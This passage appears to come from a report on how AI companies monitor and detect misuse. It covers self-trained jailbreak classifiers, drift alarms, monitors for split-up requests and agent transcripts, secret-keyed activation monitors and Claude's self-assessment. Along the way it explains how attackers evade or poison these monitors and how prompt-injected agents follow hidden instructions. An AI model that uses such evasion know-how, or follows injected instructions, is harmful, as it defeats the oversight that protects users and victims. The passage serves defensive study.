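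The experiments suggest that self-training can easily fail. When Piet and colleagues gave the classifier only one week of human labels, weekly self-training raised its recall from 95.5% to 97.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. At the longest retraining interval they tried, recall stayed at 95.5%, the same as without retraining. At a false-positive rate of 1%, weekly self-training from the same week of labels made the detector slightly worse than not retraining it. With human labels, recall stayed between 99.6% and 99.8% in all these tests.

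Retraining on less data to save computation also backfired. With a full month of initial labels and a false-positive rate of 1%, retraining on all the new data gave a recall of 99.8%. Retraining on only the half that the classifier was least sure about gave 97.8%, just below the 98.0% of the classifier that never retrained. A classifier is most likely to mislabel the cases it is least sure about, even though those are often the most useful ones for a person to label.

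### A separate method for new attacks

Piet and colleagues tested abrupt change with two attacks that were not in their data, GCG and AutoDAN. Both use a program to search for text that defeats a model's safety training, and the text GCG finds often looks like nonsense. The self-trained detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced a harmful reply and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

For such cases, the researchers built a second method, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks. It starts with conversations in which a moderation tool has flagged the model's reply as harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question attached to it. The system then combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small test model. If the replies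 contain at least five types of harm, the text is probably a universal jailbreak. A prompt that works for only one purpose tends to produce the same type of harm every time, so it fails this test.

Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would get about 100,000 false alerts daily. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to show possible new threats to analysts, who could then add examples to the main detector's training data.

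This method needs no training, but it can miss some jailbreaks. It never examines a jailbreak if the moderation tool fails to recognise the reply as harmful, and it works only if the jailbreak defeats the test model as well as the model the company runs.

### How far the result carries over

Self-training depends on assumptions that Piet and colleagues state. One is that P(y|x) stays fixed, so a prompt's correct label never changes, but a new policy or a more capable model can change it. After a policy change, a self-trained detector would keep applying the old policy, because all its labels derive from that policy. Sandoval and Topcu raised recall on their added clause to within 1.8 points of recall on the familiar rules, but they used examples labelled under the new policy.

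Another assumption is that attackers don't know about the detector or don't design prompts to avoid it. A determined attacker could also fill the training set with wrong labels by sending many harmful prompts that the classifier labels harmless. Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each new threat before Sangfor's system retrains, partly to make the system harder to poison.

The study also covers only human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message, so it doesn't address requests that a user spreads over several messages or accounts. The data are less varied than the total of 3,900 jailbreaks suggests, because the 3,000 simulated examples come from just 76 distinct texts. After a classifier has seen one of these texts, many later examples repeat it with a different question attached, which probably makes self-training look easier than it would be on a real service.

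Sangfor's experience suggests that newer attacks can differ more from earlier ones. The threats that got past its guardrail in 2026 included harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese or in mathematical symbols. Ming and colleagues report that the March version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100, of 58 on the mathematical prompts. Five rounds of retraining on other threats raised this only to 69. A sixth round, which included examples of the mathematical technique, raised it to 97. Retraining worked very well once somebody had recognised the new threat and collected examples of it.

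Self-training therefore seems best used as low-effort maintenance between human-led updates. It can keep up with the gradual rewording of known jailbreaks, but a company that relied on it alone could miss a new technique or keep enforcing an old policy without any obvious change in the detector's output.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Even a company that pays for human labels usually gets them for an unrepresentative set of cases. Card fraud researchers have studied this problem for years. In the typical system that Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a classifier ranks the day's payments by risk, and investigators phone the owners of the riskiest cards to ask whether the payments were genuine. These labels arrive quickly, but they cover only a tiny share of payments, all of which the classifier had already flagged as suspicious.

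Labels for the rest depend on customers noticing fraud and disputing it, which can take weeks. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, such as a month, the system counts it as genuine. Frauds that both the classifier and the customer missed therefore enter the training data labelled as genuine.

The same practice could do serious damage in an AI service. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 1,000 times in a month, and the detector flags 20 of those uses. Reviewers confirm that all 20 are harmful, so measured precision is 100%. If the company labels the other 980 harmless because nobody reported them, 98% of the examples of this jailbreak will be mislabeled when it retrains the detector.

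*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that when labels arrive late, an accuracy estimate is out of date but not biased, provided the delay is unrelated to both the detector's decision and the true label. If a case's chance of being labelled depends on whether the detector flagged it, the estimate is also biased, and waiting longer won't correct it. Labelling a random sample, including cases the detector passed, avoids the bias.

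Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' remedy was to train one classifier on the investigators' recent labels and another on the older, delayed ones, then combine their scores. Pooling the labels would let the many old ones outweigh the few recent ones. They found the approach effective in tests on more than 75 million card payments over three years.

AI companies get less evidence of misuse than banks get of card fraud. A cardholder has a good reason to report a stolen payment, but someone who gets help with malware has a good reason to keep quiet, and the eventual victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Banks have the same problem with money laundering, since the customer is usually complicit. Blocking can also hide evidence. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* points out that when a system automatically stops a payment, no later complaint can show whether it was fraudulent.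 An AI company that blocks a reply can still read the request, but it won't find out what the user would have done with the answer.

### Alarms for drift

If labels are slow or scarce, a company could instead watch for signs that its traffic has changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites research showing that, without labels, an alarm can detect a change in the inputs, P(x), but not a change in how likely a given input is to have a given label, P(y|x), unless the inputs change at the same time. If a company rewrote its policy on what counts as misuse, the rewrite alone would not set off such an alarm.

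A change in P(x) can also be too small or too ordinary-looking to notice. Ming and colleagues compared Sangfor's system with AdaptiveGuard, a detector that retrains when it receives unusual-looking inputs. AdaptiveGuard never flagged two new categories of misinformation as unusual, because the messages looked like normal text. Its F1 score on one of them, false claims about territorial sovereignty, was 19, compared with 99 for Sangfor's retrained version. Sangfor also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and its staff review each group. In practice, reports of new categories have come mainly from customers.

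In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested several alarms at once to detect changes in toxic online comments. One alarm compared the overall mix of short letter sequences in old and new comments. Others tracked attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, the amount of toxicity it predicted and the number of toxic comments it missed. On later comments from a dataset called Civil Comments, the letter-sequence measure reached 0.08, far below its threshold of 0.30, but the alarms for identity attacks and missed toxic comments went off.

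This is good evidence that an overall measure can hide a specific harm, but weaker evidence that a company could have detected the change in time, because every alarm that went off used labels already in the dataset. The measures that needed no labels barely changed. They did better in a second test, in which the researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and applied it to another containing hate speech written to fool detectors. Uncertainty and predicted toxicity rose sharply, while the overall measure again stayed below its threshold.

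Xin and colleagues then retrained the classifier on 800 examples, mostly ones it had got wrong or was unsure about. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% in the first test and from 71.1% to 85.2% in the second, harder test. With 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless, recall rose to 85.0% and 81.7%. Most of the gain in the second test therefore came from having any recent labelled data. Even after the better of the two updates, the classifier classified only 60% of the comments in that test correctly.

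#### An alarm for unfamiliar jailbreaks

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, designed an alarm that ignores switches between known jailbreak methods and responds only to new ones. It uses the internal activity of the model under attack to measure how unusual a prompt is for each known method, then turns this into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as unusual as the new one) ÷ (1 + total number of stored prompts)

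If a method has 199 stored prompts and only 4 are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 5 ÷ 200, or 0.025. A low p is evidence that the new prompt did not come from that method. The system averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits best. The alarm goes off if this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

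The researchers tested the alarm with eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. It detected 46% of switches to an unknown method, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole history detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 test streams that came from a single known method. The detection rate rose closely with the difference between the new method and its closest known relative, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. Methods similar to known ones were therefore missed most often, but a detector trained on their close relatives may have a better chance of catching them without an alarm.

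In a replay of recorded attacks, adding one of these alarms to existing guardrails raised the share of successful attacks they caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the test streams contained only attacks, with hundreds in a row from the same method. On a real service, attacks would be scattered among far more ordinary messages, so the company would first have to find them.

#### An alarm based on likely mistakes

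Sandoval and Topcu's alarm uses small models that read a safety classifier's internal activity and estimate the chance that each of its decisions is wrong. If likely mistakes become more common than in normal traffic, the alarm goes off and people label a fresh sample. The company can then update the small models without retraining the classifier.

In one test, researchers gradually added a new category of harm to recorded traffic until it made up 30% of the total. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, and also in 14 of 90 runs with no added harm. In 79 of 100 separate simulated cases, updating the small models restored performance to within the chosen limits, using at most 1,500 labels each time.

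The alarm's weakness is that it went off only when the new category made up a large share of traffic, 11.5% in a typical run. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would be 1.15 million conversations, compared with the 100 harmful ones in the earlier example. A company could monitor a smaller set of conversations, such as those about computer security, but a harm that affected one conversation in 100,000 would still be far too rare to set off the alarm.

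### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm indicates that something has changed, but a company also needs to know how many mistakes its detector now makes. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that a company cannot work this out from unlabelled data without further assumptions. The company could see exactly the same inputs, scores and past labels whether the current cases its system approved are all harmless or all harmful. Any guarantee about current errors therefore has to assume some limit on how labels can change.

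One common method of estimating a detector's current accuracy takes old labelled cases and gives more weight to the kinds that are now more common. Suppose a detector is right about 99% of coding conversations and 90% of role-play conversations. If the mix moves from 80% coding and 20% role-play to half of each, the estimated accuracy falls from 97.2% to 94.5%. This method assumes that P(y|x) has not changed, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes that assumption as common among such methods. If attackers have found a new role-play jailbreak, the 90% figure is out of date and the estimate is too high.

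Other methods estimate performance from the detector's own confidence. If the detector gives 1,000 conversations a 2% chance of being harmful, about 20 of them should be harmful. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 2% of conversations with that score really are harmful. A new jailbreak could get the same 2% score every time it appears, so the estimated performance would stay high while the detector missed every case. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that confidence-based estimates typically overstate performance under concept drift for this reason.

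Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tried to improve such estimates by correcting a model's confidence separately for each class. When almost every example belongs to one class, as in misuse detection, a single correction for all classes can be badly wrong for the rare one. Li and colleagues report better estimates than earlier methods on several measures of performance. Their correction still comes from past examples, so Deng's proof still applies.

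A small number of fresh human labels makes the problem much easier. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines them with a large number of labels from another model. In simplified form:

estimated error rate = error rate according to the model's labels + average correction from the human labels

Suppose that the labelling model finds errors in 2% of all cases. People then check a random sample in which the model also found errors in 2% of cases, and they find errors in 5%. Adding the 3-point difference to the model's figure for all cases gives an estimate of 5%. This corrects the model's bias without people having to check every case.

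Human labels go out of date too, and Deng proposes a way to allow for their age. A company may let its system approve cases automatically only if:

highest plausible error rate in past audits + assumed maximum daily increase × average age of the audits in days ≤ error limit

In one example from a dataset of online payments, the audits covered 6,643 payments and were 15 days old on average. The highest plausible error rate based on these audits was 1.906%, and the limit was 2%. Automatic approval was therefore justified only if the error rate could not have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

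The size of that allowance had a large effect. In Deng's simulated audits of the same dataset, the system could handle 84% of payments automatically if it assumed no drift, 5% if it allowed for an increase of 0.05 points a day, and none if it allowed for 0.1 points. But in a separate simulation where drift had pushed the error rate just above the limit, a system that assumed no drift wrongly approved automation in up to 99.96% of trials.

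AI companies could use random audits in the same way, but they would need far larger samples. Fraud made up 3.7% of the payments in Deng's test data. If only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful conversations about 99% of the time.

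## How can a monitor see misuse that is split into harmless-looking pieces?

A detector that evaluates each message on its own will miss some misuse, even if it is trained on the latest examples, because the messages may be harmful only in combination. Launderers have long split up their cash in a similar way, so that no single payment looks suspicious. Banks responded by looking at payments together. AI monitors that take a user's earlier requests into account also do better in tests, but they still miss a lot and require someone to store people's conversations.

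### How banks and lawmakers responded to split deposits

A customer who deposits $9,000 in cash four days in a row stays below the $10,000 limit for a currency transaction report. If the customer is splitting up the cash to avoid that report, this is called structuring.

Banks respond by adding the deposits up. US rules make a bank treat several cash deposits on the same business day as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person. That rule misses someone who deposits $9,000 a day, so banks also run scenarios that add up deposits over several days or weeks. A launderer can get around these by spreading the cash over several accounts or paying other people to deposit it. Banks therefore link accounts that share an owner, a signatory or an address, and add up the deposits for the whole group.

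A bank can only add up the transactions it handles. In the late 1980s a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno, Nevada, $160,000. He used cash to buy cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank, so each bank saw only one ordinary purchase.

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, even when the money was honestly earned, so prosecutors could charge Ratzlaf. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the person meant to avoid the report.

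An AI company could write a similar ban into its usage policy, but it would be harder to enforce. Repeated deposits just under $10,000 are suspicious because few honest customers have a reason to make them, but breaking a large job into small requests is a normal way to use a chatbot. Splitting is weak evidence of misuse by itself, so the monitor has to work out what the requests would accomplish together.

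### What the monitor has to remember

Researchers use the term "decomposition attack" for the AI version of structuring. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used a chatbot for each step, making requests that honest applicants also make every day, such as for help with writing cover letters and answering interview questions.

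How much of this fraud a monitor can detect depends on how far back it looks and whether it compares accounts. Suppose a gang is running 40 fake job applicants. A monitor that checks one message at a time sees a cover letter. One that checks the whole session sees a cover letter and some interview practice, which is still unremarkable. If the gang uses a single account, a monitor that checks the account's history sees 40 names with 40 different careers. If the gang opens an account for each applicant, the monitor has to link the accounts through something they share, such as a payment card. A monitor that retains information from earlier messages in this way is called stateful.

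To measure how much splitting helps an attacker, Brown and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weaker models get wrong. When they asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it answered 1.3% correctly. When they asked it for harmless-looking pieces and had a weaker model without safeguards combine the answers, the score rose to 50.6%. Lucky guesses account for part of the 50.6%, but the increase is still large.

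They then tested whether a detector could tell these pieces from harmless questions. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Llama Guard, a widely used open safety classifier, scored 0.60 when it read the pieces one at a time. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. The equivalent figures for ordinary jailbreaks were 0.71 and 0.89.

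The simplest way to add memory is to show the classifier a user's most recent prompts. But this window has a fixed size, so a busy user's older prompts drop out of it. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a model judge them together. Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, of which 20 are harmful and evenly spread. A window of the last 100 would contain about five harmful prompts, while a list of the 30 most suspicious could contain all 20.

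With this list, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained version of Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. Memory therefore seems to help most when the model that reads it can work out how the pieces fit together. A bank's software doesn't need this ability because it can add two $9,000 transactions to get $18,000, but there is no standard way to add up two mildly suspicious questions.

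The list depends on the scores used to fill it, so a piece that looks completely harmless may never get onto it. False alarms also rose sharply when attackers mixed their requests with many innocent ones. The test was made harder by drawing the harmless prompts, too, from questions on sensitive biology and computer security. But it was made easier by assuming that the company could trace every prompt to the right person, which isn't true when someone opens new accounts or uses a stolen one.

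### Noticing the harm at the right time

A monitor that reads a long series of requests also has to decide when to raise the alarm. The timing matters most for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers, because nobody can recall stolen data after an agent has sent it.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures whether monitors detect misuse and when. The three Oxford researchers assembled about 6,200 transcripts of harmful and harmless work by agents, and tested 17 monitor configurations. In some transcripts, the user has split a harmful job into pieces. Others contain a prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them.

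Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the step that achieves the attacker's overall goal. The attacker may be the user or an outsider. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

In one transcript, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window for flagging the attack runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and a flag at message 71 would be too late because the attacker has already been sent the data.

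The table shows how four of the monitors, all using the same underlying model, performed on split-up tasks. Each was allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful transcripts flagged at any time | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | What the requests add up to | 96% | 17% |
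| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a model has picked from the conversation | The quotations | 93% | 50% |

The second monitor is the best of the four by the usual measure, but it has the worst timing. It also did no better than guessing on prompt injections, with an AUC of 0.52, while the third monitor scored 0.985. The user's request is innocent in a prompt injection, so a monitor works better when it judges the agent's actions.

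Nearly all the badly timed flags on split-up tasks came too early. Pramod and colleagues found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the share counted as well timed by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five monitors they checked, so part of the problem is the window's strict starting point. Many companies would also welcome a flag at message 14 in the example, when the agent drafts the fraudulent email.

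How much an early flag matters depends on how the company responds. If the company stops the agent, it interrupts work before there is evidence of harm. If it sends the case to a reviewer, the reviewer may find nothing wrong and close it before the harm happens. The company could reduce that risk by watching the account more closely after a first flag, even if the reviewer closes the case.

When the agent refused a harmful request at the point where it would otherwise have first committed to harm, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. But a refused request is useful evidence for a company that wants to know what its users are attempting, especially if the same account later asks for the pieces separately.

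These results are probably optimistic. One AI model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and another labelled the message where the window for each split-up task opens. When a different model relabelled 40 transcripts, it chose the same message in 67.5% of them. The published figures also use the thresholds that worked best on the test data. Setting the thresholds in advance lowered the share of well-timed flags on split-up tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. At the permitted false-positive rate of 10%, the hypothetical service with 10 million daily conversations would still get about a million false alerts a day.

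The benchmark also keeps all the pieces of a task in one transcript, where the agent eventually does something visibly harmful. This may explain why the monitor that read only the latest message did so much better than the single-prompt detectors Brown and colleagues tested. In their study, the attacker assembled the final answer on their own computer, so the company never saw it. The two studies therefore test different problems, and good results on the Oxford benchmark don't mean a monitor can connect requests from separate sessions.

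### Who keeps the conversations?

A monitor can compare today's request with last week's only if somebody has stored last week's. This requirement changes little for most people, because AI companies already store ordinary users' chats. But many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company deletes each request and reply after processing.

Anthropic stopped offering such agreements as standard for its most capable models in June 2026 and began to keep prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag.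 Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that the company may keep flagged content for up to two years.

A less intrusive option is to keep only the classifiers' scores and delete the text. Anthropic already keeps such results for customers with the older zero-retention agreements. Scores can reveal an account that repeatedly comes close to the threshold. They are much less useful against misuse that is split into pieces, because each piece may get a low score and nobody can reread the text to see how the pieces fit together.

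Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept thirty days of storage because they have strict rules about who may see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, proposed that customers instead store their conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs that the customer's login credentials have been stolen. The service entered public beta on 23 November.

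When Anthropic's system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how the customer's security team then looks up the conversations, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. OpenAI has been testing a similar system that sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026).

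Anthropic's software can therefore see the content of a customer's conversations over time, but its staff can't. This works very well when credentials are stolen. A thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time, but the customer is the victim and knows what its employees normally do. It works much less well if the customer itself is behind the misuse, because the alert then goes to the suspect. A US bank, by contrast, is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them. Anthropic limits the service to eligible organisations, which should make misuse by customers themselves rarer.

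The arrangement also makes it harder for Anthropic to keep its monitor up to date. Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't use this data to train its classifiers. If a customer's traffic contains a new kind of attack, Anthropic's investigators can't read the transcripts to learn how it works, so they depend on what the customer tells them. If the automated system misses the attack, Anthropic may get no report unless the customer finds it independently.

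Each customer's security team also sees only its own cases. An attacker who used stolen credentials from five companies would leave part of the evidence with each, as Ratzlaf left one purchase at each bank. Piecing together misuse that crosses AI companies is even harder and depends on what the companies tell one another.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has also not disclosed how far back the system's rolling window goes, which determines how much an attacker could hide by spreading requests over time. It adds that Anthropic did not justify choosing 30 days for its standard policy. A longer window would catch attackers who spread their requests over a longer period, but each extra day would also mean storing more of innocent people's conversations.

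### Does it help to keep the monitor secret?

Anthropic may have a good reason not to publish the length of its window. Structuring exists because the $10,000 limit is public. Banks keep the thresholds in their own scenarios confidential, so a launderer who wants to stay below them has to guess them or learn them from an employee.

A bank can also make a threshold unpredictable. A fixed threshold of $40,000 a week never catches the customer who deposits $36,000 a week. If the bank instead picks a new threshold each week at random between $25,000 and $45,000, with every amount equally likely, the customer has a 55% chance of triggering an alert each week and a 96% chance of triggering at least one in four weeks. Even a launderer who knows the system has to stay below $25,000 a week to be sure of avoiding an alert. The bank could achieve the same by fixing the threshold at $25,000, but it would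 have to review more alerts.

AI monitors need secrecy more than bank monitors do, because many companies use openly available classifiers. An attacker can download the same classifier and test prompts against it until one gets through, and the company sees none of the failed attempts. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this private testing by giving each monitor a secret key.

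A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which mathematicians treat as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The key determines a random direction in that space. The company then trains its model so that its internal state points towards the secret direction when it writes something harmful and away from it otherwise. If h is the model's internal state and w is the secret direction, the monitor calculates:

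similarity = (h · w) ÷ (length of h × length of w)

The result is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The monitor combines the results over the whole reply and raises an alert if the total is above a threshold. Two random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly at right angles, so an attacker who builds a copy with a different key learns little about the real monitor.

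Aremu and colleagues tested this with a version of AutoDAN, the automated attack program mentioned earlier. This version also searched for prompts that would get past a copy of the monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, three monitors without keys missed 79% to 93% of the harmful replies, while the keyed one missed 37%. Practising against four different keys at once didn't seem to help the attacker against a fifth, although only 16 prompts got far enough to test this.

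The keyed monitor did much worse against attackers who ignored it, missing between 34% and 68% of harmful replies from four ordinary types of jailbreak. It still beat the other monitors on three of the four types. Secrecy mainly stopped attackers from practising and did not make the monitor good at recognising harm. The keyed monitor also lowered the model's score on a coding test by about two percentage points.

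The experiment also assumes that attackers get no feedback from the real monitor. In practice, they can learn something from an account ban or a blocked reply, and a company can't avoid giving them such feedback if it wants to prevent the harm. If the key leaked, the company would have to retrain the model with a new key.

Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Users can't contest a rule they don't know exists, and independent researchers can't test a monitor whose decisions they never see. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden detectors could enforce policies users would dispute and amount to opaque surveillance.

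Their design suggests how much has to be secret. It follows a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything except the key. Under that principle, a company could publish what its monitor looks for, how long it keeps conversations and how often it is wrong, while withholding the keys and exact thresholds. Bank examiners can already inspect confidential thresholds without publishing them. Whether to publish the length of a monitoring window is harder to decide. A patient attacker could plan around it, but customers and the public need it to judge how much the monitor can catch and how much of their data it uses.

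## How does a newly recognised harm get into the detector?

Before a detector can reliably catch a new kind of misuse, someone has to notice the misuse, work out how it differs from innocent activity and update the detector to look for that difference. The company then has to check that the new version catches misuse without flagging many innocent users.

Consider a scam in which fraudsters search social media for missing pets, then falsely tell the owners that they have found the animal injured and that a vet will operate as soon as somebody pays $400. A chatbot lets them write hundreds of these messages, each with the right name, breed and neighbourhood. Suppose an AI service has 10 million conversations a day, and 200 of them belong to this scam. All figures in this example are invented.

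### Noticing the scam

One request for help with a message about an injured dog looks kind. The scam becomes visible when someone compares many such requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, records basic features of each conversation, such as the topic and the number of exchanges, then groups similar conversations. An analyst who saw a group of 200 conversations about vet fees for lost pets, most from a few accounts, would probably look closer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues apply the layered summaries described earlier to sessions in which Claude operates a computer, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*.

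Other tips come from outsiders, such as victims and other companies, or from a company's own investigators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. Anthropic used what it learned from these cases to strengthen its safeguards.

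### Asking the model about its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a further method, called self-assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. The reason could be especially useful for a harm that has no category yet, because it might mention lost dogs and vet fees where a fixed label would only be "fraud".

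The method adds little computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in the computer's memory. The increase is less than 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese account of the system. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not the share of all harmful conversations caught. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of all harmful conversations and self-assessment caught none that it missed, self-assessment's true recall would be about 62%.

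A 1% false-positive rate would also mean about 100,000 false alerts a day in the example. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by customer organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team. This removes most random mistakes. If an innocent account has 20 conversations in a day, each with a separate 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 1,000. A lost-pet scammer with 20 conversations would almost certainly reach three. Grouping removes far fewer repeated mistakes, so a teacher who spent the day preparing a course on fraud might still be flagged for review.

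Anthropic has run self-assessment since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 gives two examples. One business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that used Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate scams in which the fraudster first wins the victim's trust. These cases are better evidence for the method than the 78% figure, since they don't depend on another classifier being right.

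A user who has deceived the model may also have deceived its self-assessment. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a small separate classifier understands less, but the jailbreak that got the main model to cooperate has not already worked on it. Suppose a lost-pet scammer claims to work for an animal shelter. If Claude believes this when it writes the message, it will probably still believe it when it assesses the exchange.

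Anthropic's tests give the objection some support. When researchers used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to the feedback that attackers get from each block. Both explanations may be true. Anthropic runs self-assessment silently, so attackers don't get that feedback, but this doesn't help if a prompt fools Claude at the first attempt. Claude also learned to write these assessments from another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is likely to miss what that model misses.

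O'Shei recommends combining self-assessment with controls that the model's own reasoning can't override. For the supposed shelter worker, one such control might be a count of the cities where the account's user claims to have found a dog that week.

### Defining the scam and its look-alikes

Suppose the analysts have found 60 conversations they are sure belong to the scam. They now need a definition that someone else could apply, such as "The user wants a message claiming that someone has found or is treating a missing pet, and the conversation indicates that the claim is false and that the purpose is to obtain money or personal details." A broader definition, such as "messages about injured pets and money", would also cover most letters from vets' offices.

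Harmless cases that resemble the scam deserve as much attention as the scam itself:

| Request | Label |
|---|---|
| A vet's receptionist wants a polite reminder about an unpaid bill | Harmless |
| A dog owner pastes in a message and asks whether it is a scam | Harmless |
| A charity wants a sample message for a leaflet warning pet owners | Harmless |
| A user wants 20 versions with different pets' names and the same payment link | Harmful |
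| A user has found an injured dog and wants to ask its owner to pay the vet | Unclear |

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with weapons of mass destruction, use written rules of this kind, called a constitution. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most dangerous controlled chemicals.

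Unclear cases are harder to deal with. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach, from the AI developer Reflection AI. The company's policy treats some computer-security work as always harmless, such as writing a patch, and some as always harmful, such as stealing passwords. Scanning a network can be either, depending on the purpose. A language model answers a fixed series of questions about each passage. If an answer is unclear, the model may follow both possibilities, and it labels the passage only if every route leads to the same verdict.

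This keeps doubtful labels out of the training data, but Alfano and colleagues also left the unlabelled passages out of their evaluation. Those passages are the hardest cases, so leaving them out will make the detector look better than it is. For the lost-pet scam, the team could keep the unclear conversations in a separate test set and have people decide how the detector should treat them.

Most AI companies already ban fraud, so this scam needs no new rule for users, but other harms might. In its *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, Anthropic commits to updating the policy as it learns about unanticipated risks.

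### Collecting and generating examples

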